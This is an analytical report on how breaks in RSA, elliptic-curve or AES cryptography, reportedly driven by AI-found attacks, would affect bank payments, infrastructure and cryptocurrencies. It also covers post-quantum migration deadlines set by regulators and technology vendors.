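| Paying another bank through T2 | Safe | Attacker can sign a false payment | Attacker can read payments but not sign them |
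| Card payment that the card's bank checks | Safe | Safe | Safe with Triple DES, forgeable with AES |
| Card payment that only the terminal checks | Attacker can copy some cards | Attacker can invent cards | Safe at the terminal |
| Sending a PIN from a cash machine | Safe | Exposed if the machine got its master key over the network | Usually safe, because most machines use Triple DES |

### If only 1,024-bit RSA fell

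A bank's customers would probably notice nothing if someone broke 1,024-bit RSA, because web certificates stopped using it more than a decade ago (McPherrin, 2026, *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*). For fun, McPherrin factored an even shorter key, a 512-bit one belonging to a certificate authority that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. A thief couldn't use it, because a broken key is dangerous only while some software still trusts it, and Netscape removed that authority in 2002.

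Some chip cards are more exposed because their own RSA keys can be as short as 1,024 bits, the minimum length FS-ISAC gives. The card's bank signs that key with a longer one, and the card network signs the bank's key. Visa requires bank keys of at least 1,408 bits in any certificate that expires after 2019. An attacker who broke one card's key could therefore make a copy that a terminal with no live connection would accept, but could not create new cards. Factoring a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million at the current estimate, far more than an attacker could gain from a few train fares.

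Email might be a better target, because many mail servers still sign outgoing messages with 1,024-bit keys. A criminal who broke a bank's mail key could send messages that passed as coming from the bank's domain. Google DeepMind's agents have made keys of this length easier to attack, as Kovacs reported. The sensible response is to find and replace the remaining ones, which a bank could do without waiting for new technology.

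### If all RSA and elliptic curves fell

This break would affect nearly every step of the payment. An eavesdropper could work out the secret that the phone and the bank's server had agreed on, then read the customer's password and account details. The eavesdropper could get the card number, expiry date and three-digit security code of anyone buying something online in the same way. FS-ISAC notes that in Europe those details are often not enough to make a payment, because the rules require a further check on the cardholder.

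Recorded traffic would stay secret if the connection also used ML-KEM. But an attacker could impersonate the bank, because the certificates that identify it still depend on RSA or elliptic curves. Someone who could redirect a customer's traffic would present a forged certificate and agree on a new ML-KEM secret with the customer's phone, and could then read whatever the phone sent.

Another reason forgery would do more harm than eavesdropping is that an attacker would have to break fewer keys. Each new connection uses a new key-agreement value, but a signing key may stay in use for years. Suppose breaking a key costs $10,000 and a bank's customers open its app ten million times a day. Reading one day's traffic would cost $100 billion, compared with $10,000 to break the key that signs the bank's payments.

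With that key, the attacker could try to transfer money out of the bank's account. The bank keeps its private key inside a hardware security module, but this protects only against someone trying to copy the key out. Here the attacker would calculate it from the public key in the bank's certificate. In its trial of post-quantum signatures on a test version of T2, BIS found that the system rejected messages signed with an unknown key and would not settle payments without a matching certificate in its central records. These checks would not stop an attacker who had recovered a registered bank's key.

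False software updates could do even wider damage. In 2020 about 18,000 organisations installed an update to SolarWinds' network software in which Russian spies had hidden a back door. The update carried the company's genuine signature because the spies had got into the system that built it. After a public-key break, an attacker could forge such a signature without getting into the software company's systems. To get the false update onto a bank's computers, the attacker would still need to compromise a download server or control the network between the server and the bank.

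Whether a break led to theft or to a halt in services would depend mostly on who knew about it. An attacker with a secret method would do best to steal from a few rich targets and hope that the victims blamed a stolen key. Once the authorities knew, they could no longer trust the signature on any payment, and the safest response would be to suspend payments until they had another way to check them. BIS warns that even brief doubts about cryptographic safeguards might make investors pull money out of markets that seemed at risk. It also cites simulations in which impairing one of the largest participants in a payment system blocks the flow of money between many others, and central banks may have to step in.

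The most alarming estimate BIS quotes comes from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. In 2023 it put the indirect losses from a quantum attack on Fedwire, the main US system for large payments, at $2 trillion to $3.3 trillion, or 10% to 17% of the country's output. For comparison, US output fell by about 4% in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The estimate is best read as a worst case, because a central bank can lend freely, extend its opening hours and process the most urgent payments by other means. Even so, stopped payments would probably cost far more than stolen ones.

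Estonia faced a smaller version of this problem in 2017, when researchers found that a flaw in a widely used chip made its RSA keys much easier to factor, at an estimated cost of tens of thousands of dollars for a 2,048-bit key. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had such keys, and people used the cards to log in to their banks and sign contracts. The government suspended the affected certificates in November, and cardholders renewed them online or at an office. No thefts were discovered. Estonia recovered quickly because the cards could also use elliptic curves, which would not be an option if both methods were broken at the same time.

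### If AES fell

An attacker who could recover AES keys from recorded traffic could read most of what banks send and store. Post-quantum cryptography would not help, because most connections that use ML-KEM still encrypt their data with AES. If the attack were fast enough to work while a connection was open, the attacker could also change the payee's account number in a payment sent from a customer's phone to the bank.

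Payments between banks would hold up better because the signature on a T2 message would still be valid only for the exact message the bank signed. Card payments would be largely unaffected because most still rely on Triple DES, which experts have advised banks to replace. Banks that had followed that advice would be worse off.

Stored keys are the weak point. FS-ISAC explains that banks hold the keys at the top of each hierarchy in hardware but often keep many lower keys outside that hardware, encrypted. If those keys were encrypted with AES, an attacker who had stolen a copy could use a break in AES to decrypt them and might find signing keys among them.

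Web connections could recover within days, because the current version of TLS also supports ChaCha20, a cipher with a different design that most browsers and large websites can already use. Operators would only need to change a setting on the server. Re-encrypting databases and backups would take much longer, and it would not protect copies that had already been stolen.

### What would still hold

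EMVCo's *Cryptography standard enables robust EMV® Contact Chip security long-term* describes cryptography as one of the layers that protect card payments. Several of the other layers would still work even if all public-key methods were broken.

Shared secret keys, like the one in a chip card, are the strongest of these. A forged card could pass the check at an offline terminal, but the bank would reject it as soon as the terminal went online. Shops could therefore remove most of the danger by sending every payment to the bank for approval, though FS-ISAC points out that cards would then no longer work where there is no connection.

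Banks could use shared keys more widely. Auer and colleagues note that TLS already accepts keys that the two sides have exchanged in advance, for example when a manufacturer installs one in a device. But the keys are hard to distribute. If each of 1,000 banks needed a separate key for every other bank, they would need 499,500 keys. A settlement system would need only 1,000, because each bank would share a key only with the central bank. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Key Considerations for Financial Sector Participants* (2026) accepts such arrangements as a complement to post-quantum methods in some settings, but warns about their cost and complexity. Shared keys also can't settle disputes over who wrote a message, as signatures can, because either the bank or the central bank could have written it.

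Closed networks are another barrier, because an attacker with a forged signature still has to get the false payment into a network that accepts connections only from registered institutions. But these networks also use public-key methods to recognise their members, so a break would weaken this barrier too. The remaining protections would be physical, such as private lines and the need to be inside a member's building or computers.

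Limits and fraud monitoring apply to the payment itself, so they don't depend on how the sender proved who they were. If customers can send at most €5,000 a day, an attacker who takes over 10,000 accounts can steal at most €50 million a day, and has to find accounts to receive it. Banks also check whether a card is lost or stolen, whether the account has enough money and whether the purchase is unusual for the customer.

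In the Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016, the thieves' payment orders passed authentication, but these controls limited the loss. The New York Fed's screening held up most of the orders. A bank along the route questioned a misspelt name in one order, and $20 million was recovered from Sri Lanka. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

The thieves had also planned for reconciliation, the routine in which a bank compares its own records with those of the institutions that hold its money. They disabled the printer that recorded the bank's Swift messages and struck just before a weekend. By the time staff in Dhaka understood what had happened, offices in New York had closed. Reconciliation can't stop a false payment, but it limits how long an attacker can keep making them. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that disruptions on payment platforms can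 be hard to detect and undo.

Card purchases are the easiest payments to reverse, because a cardholder can usually dispute them for months. Large payments between banks are the hardest, because a system like T2 will not cancel a payment once it has settled. The victim then needs the receiving bank to return the money or a court to order its return. Banks value this finality because it lets them safely pass on money they have just received, but it also helps a thief who has forged a payment.

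All these controls run on computers that install signed updates, and administrators often log in to them with RSA or elliptic-curve keys. An attacker who used a forged update to get inside could raise the limits or switch off the monitoring. The controls would give a bank days or weeks to respond, but they would not let it operate normally for years.

### What an eavesdropper can keep

Attackers may already be recording encrypted traffic to decrypt after a break. The recordings would be easy to store. If each of those ten million daily sessions with the bank took up a megabyte, a year of them would fit on about 180 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Tapping the cables is harder, though intelligence agencies have done it for decades.

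By a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some data will be exposed too early if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the encryption add up to more than the years until a break. If a bank needs ten years of secrecy, takes five years to switch and faces a break in twelve, what it sends in the first two years will stay secret long enough, but what it sends in the next three will become readable before its ten years are up. The possibility that AI will find an attack for ordinary computers makes the time until a break much harder to guess.

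Much of what a bank sends loses its value long before then. One-time codes expire in minutes and cards in a few years, and customers can change their passwords. EMVCo's *Quantum Computing and EMV Chip* says that recording chip payments for later decryption is not a concern, because the codes in a payment only have to prove that it is genuine when it is made.

Other data stays useful to an attacker for years. A customer's name, date of birth and tax number rarely change. Ten years of payments can reveal an illness, an affair or a political donation, and even old records can be used for blackmail. Technology Decisions' *Payment industry urged to act now on quantum threats* also mentions compliance archives. These can include reports on customers whom a bank suspected of money laundering, some of whom were innocent. BIS notes that financial data often has to stay confidential for decades.

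Keys can be worth recording too, such as a master key that a bank sends to a cash machine and then leaves unchanged for years.

An attacker can't store up forgeries in the same way, since a false signature is useful only if someone accepts it. But some signatures must remain good evidence for decades. If a couple signed a 30-year mortgage electronically in 2026, the lender might need to prove it in 2050. If the signature scheme had been broken by then, either side could claim that the other had forged the contract. Auer and colleagues suggest that institutions may have to revoke such signatures and have the contracts signed again, or add a quantum-safe countersignature. Institutions have to do this while the original signature is still good evidence, so a sudden break would leave lenders relying on dated copies and payment records.

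### Power, water, telecoms and air traffic

Banks depend on other industries whose equipment is much harder to change. A controller in an electrical substation, for example, may run for 20 or 30 years. Many such devices check the signature on new software using a public key that the manufacturer stored in permanent memory. If that signature method fails, an attacker can write software that passes the check and then blocks every later update. The owner would then have to send someone to replace the device. Replacing a million devices would take 500 technicians 200 working days if each technician replaced ten a day.

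Auer and colleagues advise that devices that must check software updates may need post-quantum signatures from the day they leave the factory. Chrome and Firefox recently blocked a certificate authority's broken keys within hours, but Linux systems and connected devices could take years to do the same, according to Ivezic (2026), in *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*.

The effects would vary widely by industry, partly because some of the oldest equipment uses no cryptography. Modbus, a language for industrial controllers from 1979 that is still common in power and water systems, has no way to check who sent a command, so its users rely on keeping outsiders off the network. A break of RSA would matter there only if it let an attacker through the encrypted connections that engineers use for remote access.

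A break would affect newer equipment more. Britain's smart electricity meters check an elliptic-curve signature before they carry out a command to disconnect a home. Someone who could forge those commands might disconnect many homes at once, and a sudden drop in demand can destabilise a grid. However, the network that carries the commands can hold back unusually large batches of them.

The best defence is people on site who can run the equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also overwrote the software in devices that linked the control rooms to substations. Crews drove out and restored the power by hand within hours, although remote control took far longer to repair. Water systems have similar protection, because operators can work pumps and valves by hand and test the water before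 it reaches anyone. A company that has cut its field staff and automated everything is less able to work this way.

Mobile networks, like card payments, authenticate users with shared secret keys. The SIM card and the phone company hold the same key, so a public-key break would not let an attacker clone an ordinary SIM. Phones that download their SIM as software are more vulnerable because the download contains that key and is protected by elliptic-curve encryption. After a break, anyone who had recorded the download could extract the key and impersonate the phone. This would hurt banks that send login codes by text message.

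A break would hardly affect the radio signals used in air traffic control. Pilots and controllers talk over open radio, and airliners broadcast their positions without encryption or signatures, so anyone with the right transmitter can already send false positions. Controllers compare the broadcasts with radar and with what pilots tell them. The danger is to the ground networks that carry flight plans and radar data, and to software updates for aircraft and control centres. If operators could no longer trust those, they would space flights further apart or ground them. As with bank payments, the likely result is a deliberate stoppage, because stopping would be safer than carrying on.

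### Cryptocurrencies

Bitcoin has almost none of these other layers. An owner spends coins by publishing a signature made with a 256-bit elliptic curve, and the computers that maintain the shared ledger accept any valid signature. No bank checks that the owner meant to pay, and no fraud department or daily limit applies unless the owner has arranged one. Once the ledger has recorded a theft, only the thief can send the coins back.

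Some coins would be more exposed than others. Most Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the public key, so an attacker cannot start breaking the key until the owner spends from that address and reveals it. The attacker would then have to finish before the payment enters the ledger, which typically takes about ten minutes. But the public keys are permanently visible for many of the earliest coins, usually estimated at about 1.7 million, and for any coins left at an address that someone has already spent from. An attacker could take as long as necessary to break those keys.

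A cryptocurrency's users can agree to change its rules to reverse a theft, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after about 3.6 million ether was stolen. They knew which coins had been taken and who had owned them. If someone broke elliptic-curve cryptography, a thief's signature would look exactly like the owner's, so the ledger alone could not show which payments to reverse. A bank would still have its customers' names, their past behaviour and its own records to help identify fraudulent payments.

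## What governments and financial regulators have told banks to do

The firmest deadlines for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography apply to governments, while private banks have mostly received advice. Financial regulators have pressed banks harder on other matters, such as fixing software flaws quickly and preparing for an outage that affects many firms at once. Neither task requires new encryption or would become much easier with it.

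### The NSA's guidance of December 2026

*NSA urges faster post-quantum cryptography rollouts amid AI advances* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the NSA wrote its guidance for the agencies that run national security systems, their technical staff and their suppliers. That doesn't include ordinary commercial banks, but the guidance is the most detailed official response to the AI discoveries so far, and security staff at many banks will have read it.

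gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists its six actions. Operators should find out where they use cryptography, move their TLS connections to version 1.3, and set up certificate authorities that sign with post-quantum methods. They should then replace certificates and code-signing keys, and update software and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device). Equipment that can't be upgraded needs separate treatment, including live monitoring for weak cryptography.

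For the first action, the NSA wants operators to look especially for methods outside its approved lists. Its examples include every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, so P-256 and the curve that Bitcoin uses are both included. Two other examples are EdDSA, a signature method common in administrators' logins, and pairing-based cryptography, which some cryptocurrencies use. The last two, DSA signatures and outdated forms of Diffie–Hellman key agreement, have almost disappeared from the web.

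Matishak and Martin describe this as an instruction to find and remove the methods. The instruction is milder in the passage that Valsorda quotes, where operators are told to "record" what they use and replacement comes in a later step. The NSA does not call any of the methods broken.

As a stopgap, the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root certificates, on which all the other certificates in a system depend. A footnote allows 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds this odd. NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits of security and P-256 at 128, yet the NSA makes an exception only for the weaker one. Either P-256 is now weaker than NIST estimates, or the NSA knows of old systems that can use only 2,048-bit RSA and of none that can use P-256 but not P-384. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, sees less need to explain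 the advice by a new attack, since the NSA already preferred those key sizes.

Even the stopgap would be a lot of work for a bank that applied it to all its certificates. Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates the company sees among its customers still use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum.

The NSA also relaxed an old objection to hybrid encryption. Valsorda takes the new wording as permission to use the most widely available hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. The NSA had just told operators to look for this family of curves, but a weak curve does no harm in a hybrid as long as ML-KEM is secure, because an attacker has to break both.

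The nearest deadline is 1 January 2027, when new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that the guidance came out 30 days before this deadline. The deadline comes from a policy of the committee that sets rules for these systems, and was not prompted by AI. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the year by which all of these systems must be quantum-resistant. In conference slides from March, Stern (2026) lists a 2025 revision of the policy that set the timetable, and expects no major changes to the list of approved algorithms. On 1 October, two months before the AI warning, the NSA (2026) announced further post-quantum measures and mentioned only quantum computers as the threat.

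The January rule could still help banks, because manufacturers sell some of the same routers and security hardware to the military and to companies. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its own firmware. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer should know that before signing the contract.

### Executive Order 14412

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. Accounts of its deadlines differ. Otto reports that the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish, but must move their most valuable and sensitive systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031.

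The second account fits the related documents better. The White House's memo to agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), sets an objective of removing "as much quantum risk as feasible" by 31 December 2030, an odd phrase if everything had to be finished by then. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) also gives separate federal milestones, 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures.

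NIST published its own timetable on 27 October, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, which means people may still use them but accept a risk. After 2035, its standards will disallow them. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the 2030 date covers every approved key size. The draft had applied it only to the weaker ones, such as 2,048-bit RSA. A bank that moves to 3,072-bit keys therefore faces the same NIST deadlines, although it gains time against an attack on 2,048-bit keys.

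This timetable was five weeks old when NIST decided to replace it. According to Soghoian's summary of its 3 December statement, NIST promised a more aggressive schedule soon and told organisations to speed up their plans. It also said that cryptographers, including its own, should reconsider how long today's methods will remain adequate. Banks that planned around 2030 and 2035 should expect at least one of those dates to change.

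The order's deadlines apply to federal agencies. Politicians have cited banking as a reason for the order, and *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, lists financial transactions among the things a quantum computer could expose. In their joint statement of 2 December, the agencies listed financial services among the industries with a "responsibility to provide safe, secure, and resilient services" and promised to work more closely with those industries.

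The order will still affect banks indirectly. Banks follow NIST's standards, so a method that NIST disallows will become hard to defend to an auditor or a court. A bank that exchanges data with a federal agency will also have to support whatever method the agency switches to.

### Other countries' timetables

Britain has kept the timetable that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2025, under which organisations should have a plan by 2028, finish their most important changes by the start of 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026), published at midday on 2 December, reports that the NCSC advised organisations to keep to that timetable. After the NSA's warning later the same day, the NCSC called for "urgent action" but kept the same dates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography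 Advice* (2026) observes that only the tone and the reason had changed.

The agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, was firmer the next day. He said some people thought the deadlines were optional, and told them, "These aren't optional." *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also reports his advice that the public "should not worry about their bank account security". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and thought it would remain a matter for national security. But the NCSC can't fine a bank that misses a date, so the deadlines are optional in law unless a financial regulator adopts them.

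The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, asked most users for a "measured approach" and called for urgency only from organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology. Large banks have all three. In the same statement, which Otto quotes, he said that organisations could already adopt the NCSC's recommended settings for TLS and find out what their cloud providers were planning. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also urges organisations to build in the ability to change cryptographic methods again.

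In the European Union, a roadmap that member states agreed in June 2025 calls for work to start by the end of 2026 and for high-risk systems to switch by the end of 2030. EU banks also have a legal duty, with no deadline. Rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, require a bank's encryption policy to provide for changing its methods when cryptanalysis advances. A bank that can't make a necessary change must take other measures to reduce the risk. A supervisor could therefore ask an EU bank today to explain what it has done about P-256.

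Australia's signals intelligence agency has told government bodies to stop using RSA and elliptic curves by the end of 2030, one of the earliest deadlines set. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, addressed banks directly in a non-binding roadmap in January 2026.

| Source | Date | Audience | Instruction on encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
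| Australian Signals Directorate | December 2024 | Government bodies | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves by the end of 2030 |
| UK NCSC | 2025, repeated December 2026 | All large organisations | Finish the most important changes by 1 January 2031 and the rest by 2035 |
| EU member states | June 2025 | National authorities and critical industries | Start by the end of 2026; switch high-risk systems by the end of 2030 |
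| G7 Cyber Expert Group | January 2026 | Banks and financial authorities | Aim for critical systems by 2030–32 and the rest by 2035 |
| Executive Order 14412 | June 2026 | US federal agencies | For the most important systems, key agreement by 2030 and signatures by 2031 |
| NIST | October 2026 | Users of its standards | Move off RSA and elliptic curves by 2035; earlier dates to come |
| NSA | December 2026 | National security systems and their suppliers | Speed up; buy only quantum-resistant products from 1 January 2027 |

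The dates are close enough together that an international bank could work to the earliest. Differences in the algorithms countries choose may be a bigger problem. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, from the mobile industry trade body GSMA, shows many countries following NIST's choices, but China spent the months up to June 2026 collecting proposals for its own algorithms. A bank with branches in Shanghai and New York may have to run both China's algorithms and NIST's.

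### Patching faster and planning for outages

After the Five Eyes warned about AI and hacking in June, financial regulators sent messages in the summer that had almost nothing to do with ciphers. Out-Law News' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder* describes several of them.

| Source | Date (2026) | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | June | Organisations in general | Prepare for frontier AI to change attack and defence within months |
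| EU banking, insurance and markets authorities | Summer | Financial firms | Suggested ways to reduce the risk from frontier AI |
| Australian regulators | August | Financial firms | Attackers can find and exploit in minutes flaws that took experts months |
| Andrew Bailey, for the Financial Stability Board | August | G20 governments, financial firms and their suppliers | Fix flaws faster; prepare for several firms failing together |
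| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Late August or early September | Firms it regulates | AI is exposing existing weaknesses, which firms may have to fix faster |

Bailey also criticized governments over a problem that banks can't fix, however well they patch their systems. He told the G20 that many countries had no procedures for managing the development and release of advanced AI models.

To patch faster, a bank needs to know what software it runs, test updates quickly and sometimes accept a short interruption. To plan for outages, a bank has to assume that patching has failed or a supplier has gone down, so it needs clean backups and a way to make urgent payments without its usual systems. British banks already have a legal duty to plan for outages. Since March 2025, they have had to show that disruption to their important services would not last longer than limits they set themselves,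 even in severe but plausible cases.

On 4 December the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warned that Britain was unprepared for cyber and hybrid attacks, after firms' plans failed in a simulated attack on cables and satellites (YAC News, *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks*, 2026). Post-quantum encryption would not have helped in that exercise, because a cut cable carries no traffic.

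The same engineers often have to do all this work, so the order matters. Valsorda, who is more worried about elliptic curves than most, puts the move to post-quantum methods ahead of everything else in cryptography, but says that flaws letting attackers run their own code on a server may still matter more. That seems right for a bank, because attackers are exploiting software flaws now and nobody has reported an attack that breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. The exception is traffic that must stay secret for years, which somebody may already be recording to decrypt later.

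### Whether the agencies confused the public

Critics of the December messages mostly accept the advice, but they object that the agencies announced new AI discoveries and an old quantum programme together without explaining how the two are related. Keenan Skelly, who runs Divergent Labs, told gHale that the NSA had already recommended the algorithms in the guidance and that the only change was a faster timetable.

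The coverage suggests that readers were confused. gHale's article begins by saying that quantum computing has arrived, "believe it or not". Deutscher reports that the agencies said AI's discoveries posed no threat to encryption, but they had ruled out only an immediate and widespread threat. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk may be serious, but said it was neither imminent nor pervasive. Garrett found that people variously took the NSA's document to show that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended on the circumstances.

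Soghoian complains that NIST named no algorithms in its statement and did not link to it from its home page or news pages. The statement refers only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards, which leaves unclear whether the new problem involves quantum computers.

That question affects what a bank should replace first. Under the executive order, agencies replace key agreement a year before signatures. This makes sense against quantum computers, since an enemy can record traffic now and decrypt it later but can't forge a signature until the machine exists. If AI has found an attack that runs on ordinary computers, forgery could come first, and a bank that followed the order's sequence would replace its payment signatures last. Hurst and Valsorda both warn about this, and Valsorda now treats post-quantum signatures as an immediate need. The NSA asked for new certificate authorities and code-signing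 keys but did not explain why they had become more urgent.

The NSA also wrote its advisory for an unusual audience. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin calls the warning "scary-sounding" and notes that the agency has secrets to keep for 75 years or more. Few bank records need protection that long.

Soghoian raises a more serious possibility, that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence of this, but he points out that the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If the agency did stay silent, banks lost years in which they could have made the change without rushing.

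The agencies say they issued the joint statement because AI is improving quickly and infrastructure changes slowly. They see no immediate danger, but argue that industry and government must therefore upgrade together. The post-quantum standards are a remedy for both quantum computers and AI. In a post that Tsai reproduces, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for them.

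Hurst makes the best argument for a public warning. He says a warning reaches buyers and vendors at the same time, and gives engineers something to show a purchasing department that asks why a contract needs a new requirement. He also notes that federal agencies have been slow to act on earlier deadlines. The White House budget office told them to add digital signatures to their internet domain records by December 2009, and nearly seventeen years later NIST's scans still find federal domains without them.

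This justifies an early warning, but not such a vague one. Whitehouse declined to say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. Disclosing that would have helped attackers much less than naming an algorithm, and banks would have known whether to replace their signatures first.

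## How vendors and banks are replacing their encryption

A bank can't replace its encryption alone, because most of it is built into other companies' products, such as browsers, phones, databases, payment terminals and hardware security modules. Some of these companies have acted quickly since the warning of 2 December, but they have mostly changed products that were already easy to update.

### What the technology companies have promised

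Eight companies issued a two-sentence statement that evening. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, with no bank or card network among them. The companies ask organisations to move to NIST's post-quantum algorithms and to "accelerate the migration as soon as possible", and say they are working to help. They set no deadline and disclose nothing about what the AI models found. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge*, reports that the day's announcements left many observers wondering whether the danger had already arrived.

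Cloudflare aims to finish its own move to post-quantum encryption in 2029, according to Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*. It chose that date in April because of advances in quantum computing. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline as researchers narrow the path to* reports that Google adopted the same roadmap. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, but unlike banks, they don't have to update cash machines.

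Google took the most concrete step so far on 3 December, when it announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256, the elliptic curve at the centre of the rumours. From 15 March 2027, anyone who visits a website with a certificate from such an authority will see a full-page warning. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 authority. Google's own certificate business accounts for about two-thirds of these, so most of the work falls to Google.

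*Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) notes that Google did not explain why it singled out P-256. According to Hurst, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes a significant advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers. Mozilla did not name the system. Hurst at first doubted Filippo Valsorda's theory that the advance weakens 256-bit curves, but now thinks Chrome's decision supports it.

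A bank should only need to renew the certificate for its public website. Banks often run private certificate authorities for their internal systems, and Chrome's rule does not apply to these, so those banks will have to find and replace their own P-256 keys on their own initiative. The replacements that Chrome will accept in March use RSA or a larger elliptic curve, and a quantum computer could break either.

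### How a hybrid key exchange works

Google also urges website operators to adopt a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. It combines X25519, a key agreement on a 256-bit elliptic curve, with the middle-sized version of ML-KEM. When a customer's phone connects to a bank, the exchange works like this:

1. The phone picks a secret number a and computes the point aG, which takes up 32 bytes. It also generates a new ML-KEM key pair. It sends the point and the ML-KEM public key, 1,216 bytes in all, and keeps a and the ML-KEM private key.
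2. The server picks its own secret number b and computes bG and abG. It then uses the phone's ML-KEM public key to produce a second secret and an encrypted message that carries it. It sends back bG and the encrypted message, 1,120 bytes in all.
3. The phone computes abG from bG and recovers the second secret with its ML-KEM private key. Both sides now have the same two secrets of 32 bytes each.
4. Each side joins the two secrets end to end and puts them through a hash function, along with a record of the messages so far. The result supplies the keys for AES.

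An eavesdropper who records all this and later learns to solve discrete logarithms can work out abG, but the 32 bytes from ML-KEM could still have any of 2^256 values, and knowing half of a hash function's input doesn't reveal half of its output. An attacker who could break only ML-KEM would have the same problem with abG. If the curve had a 20% chance of failing within ten years and ML-KEM had a 5% chance, and the two failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The true figure would be higher because people are using the same AI models to search for attacks on both.

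The hybrid protects only the secrecy of the connection, because the server still proves its identity with an ordinary signature.

### ML-KEM alone or with a curve

Engineers disagree about whether to keep the elliptic curve. In the summer of 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS standard, held what amounted to a vote on a specification for using ML-KEM alone. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a cr.yp.to blog post by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, urged people to oppose the specification. Bernstein is not neutral, since he designed the curve that X25519 uses and helped design rivals to ML-KEM, but he gives evidence that others can check.

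Bernstein compares the elliptic curve to a seatbelt, because it adds almost no overhead and limits the damage if something else fails. He thinks that failure could easily come from the software. The reference program for ML-KEM has already needed three rounds of emergency patches because its running time leaked information about keys, and most other ML-KEM libraries have issued similar patches. In a hybrid, such a leak exposes only one of the two secrets.

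He also argues that attacks on lattices keep improving. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice scheme of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations. Later papers have each lowered that estimate by a few bits, and such a scheme is now far weaker than the 2010 paper estimated. Two more improvements to the attacks appeared in late 2025.

Bernstein quotes a defence of using ML-KEM alone. It claims, among other things, that no known attack uses ML-KEM's extra structure to do better than general lattice attacks at the sizes in use. Bernstein answers with Ogilvie's paper of February 2026, which describes an attack that uses this structure to save a few bits. That refutes the claim as worded but doesn't threaten anyone's data.

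The other claim is that lattices have a proof linking random keys to the hardest cases, while RSA and elliptic curves do not. Bernstein replies that nobody has such a proof for lattices of even 10,000 dimensions, and ML-KEM uses at most 1,024. Elliptic curves do have a link of this kind. Suppose someone can solve most discrete logarithms on a curve but cannot find k for one point, kG. Adding rG for a random r gives a random point, (k + r)G. Solving for k + r and subtracting r gives k, so no point on the curve is much harder than the average one.

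A better argument for using ML-KEM alone is simplicity. A hybrid needs more code and testing, and somebody will have to remove the curve once quantum computers make it useless. Valsorda thinks simplicity is probably why the NSA used to advise against hybrids. On a web connection, though, dropping the curve saves only 32 of the phone's 1,216 bytes.

The November lattice papers support Bernstein's general worry. In June he asked whether attacks on the most structured lattices, those of rank 1, would extend to the higher ranks that ML-KEM uses. Anthropic's attack does extend to them, though it beats older methods only at sizes nobody uses. A hybrid would not stop this attack, because anyone with a quantum computer able to run it could break the elliptic curve much more easily. The curve helps only against attacks that break ML-KEM on ordinary computers.

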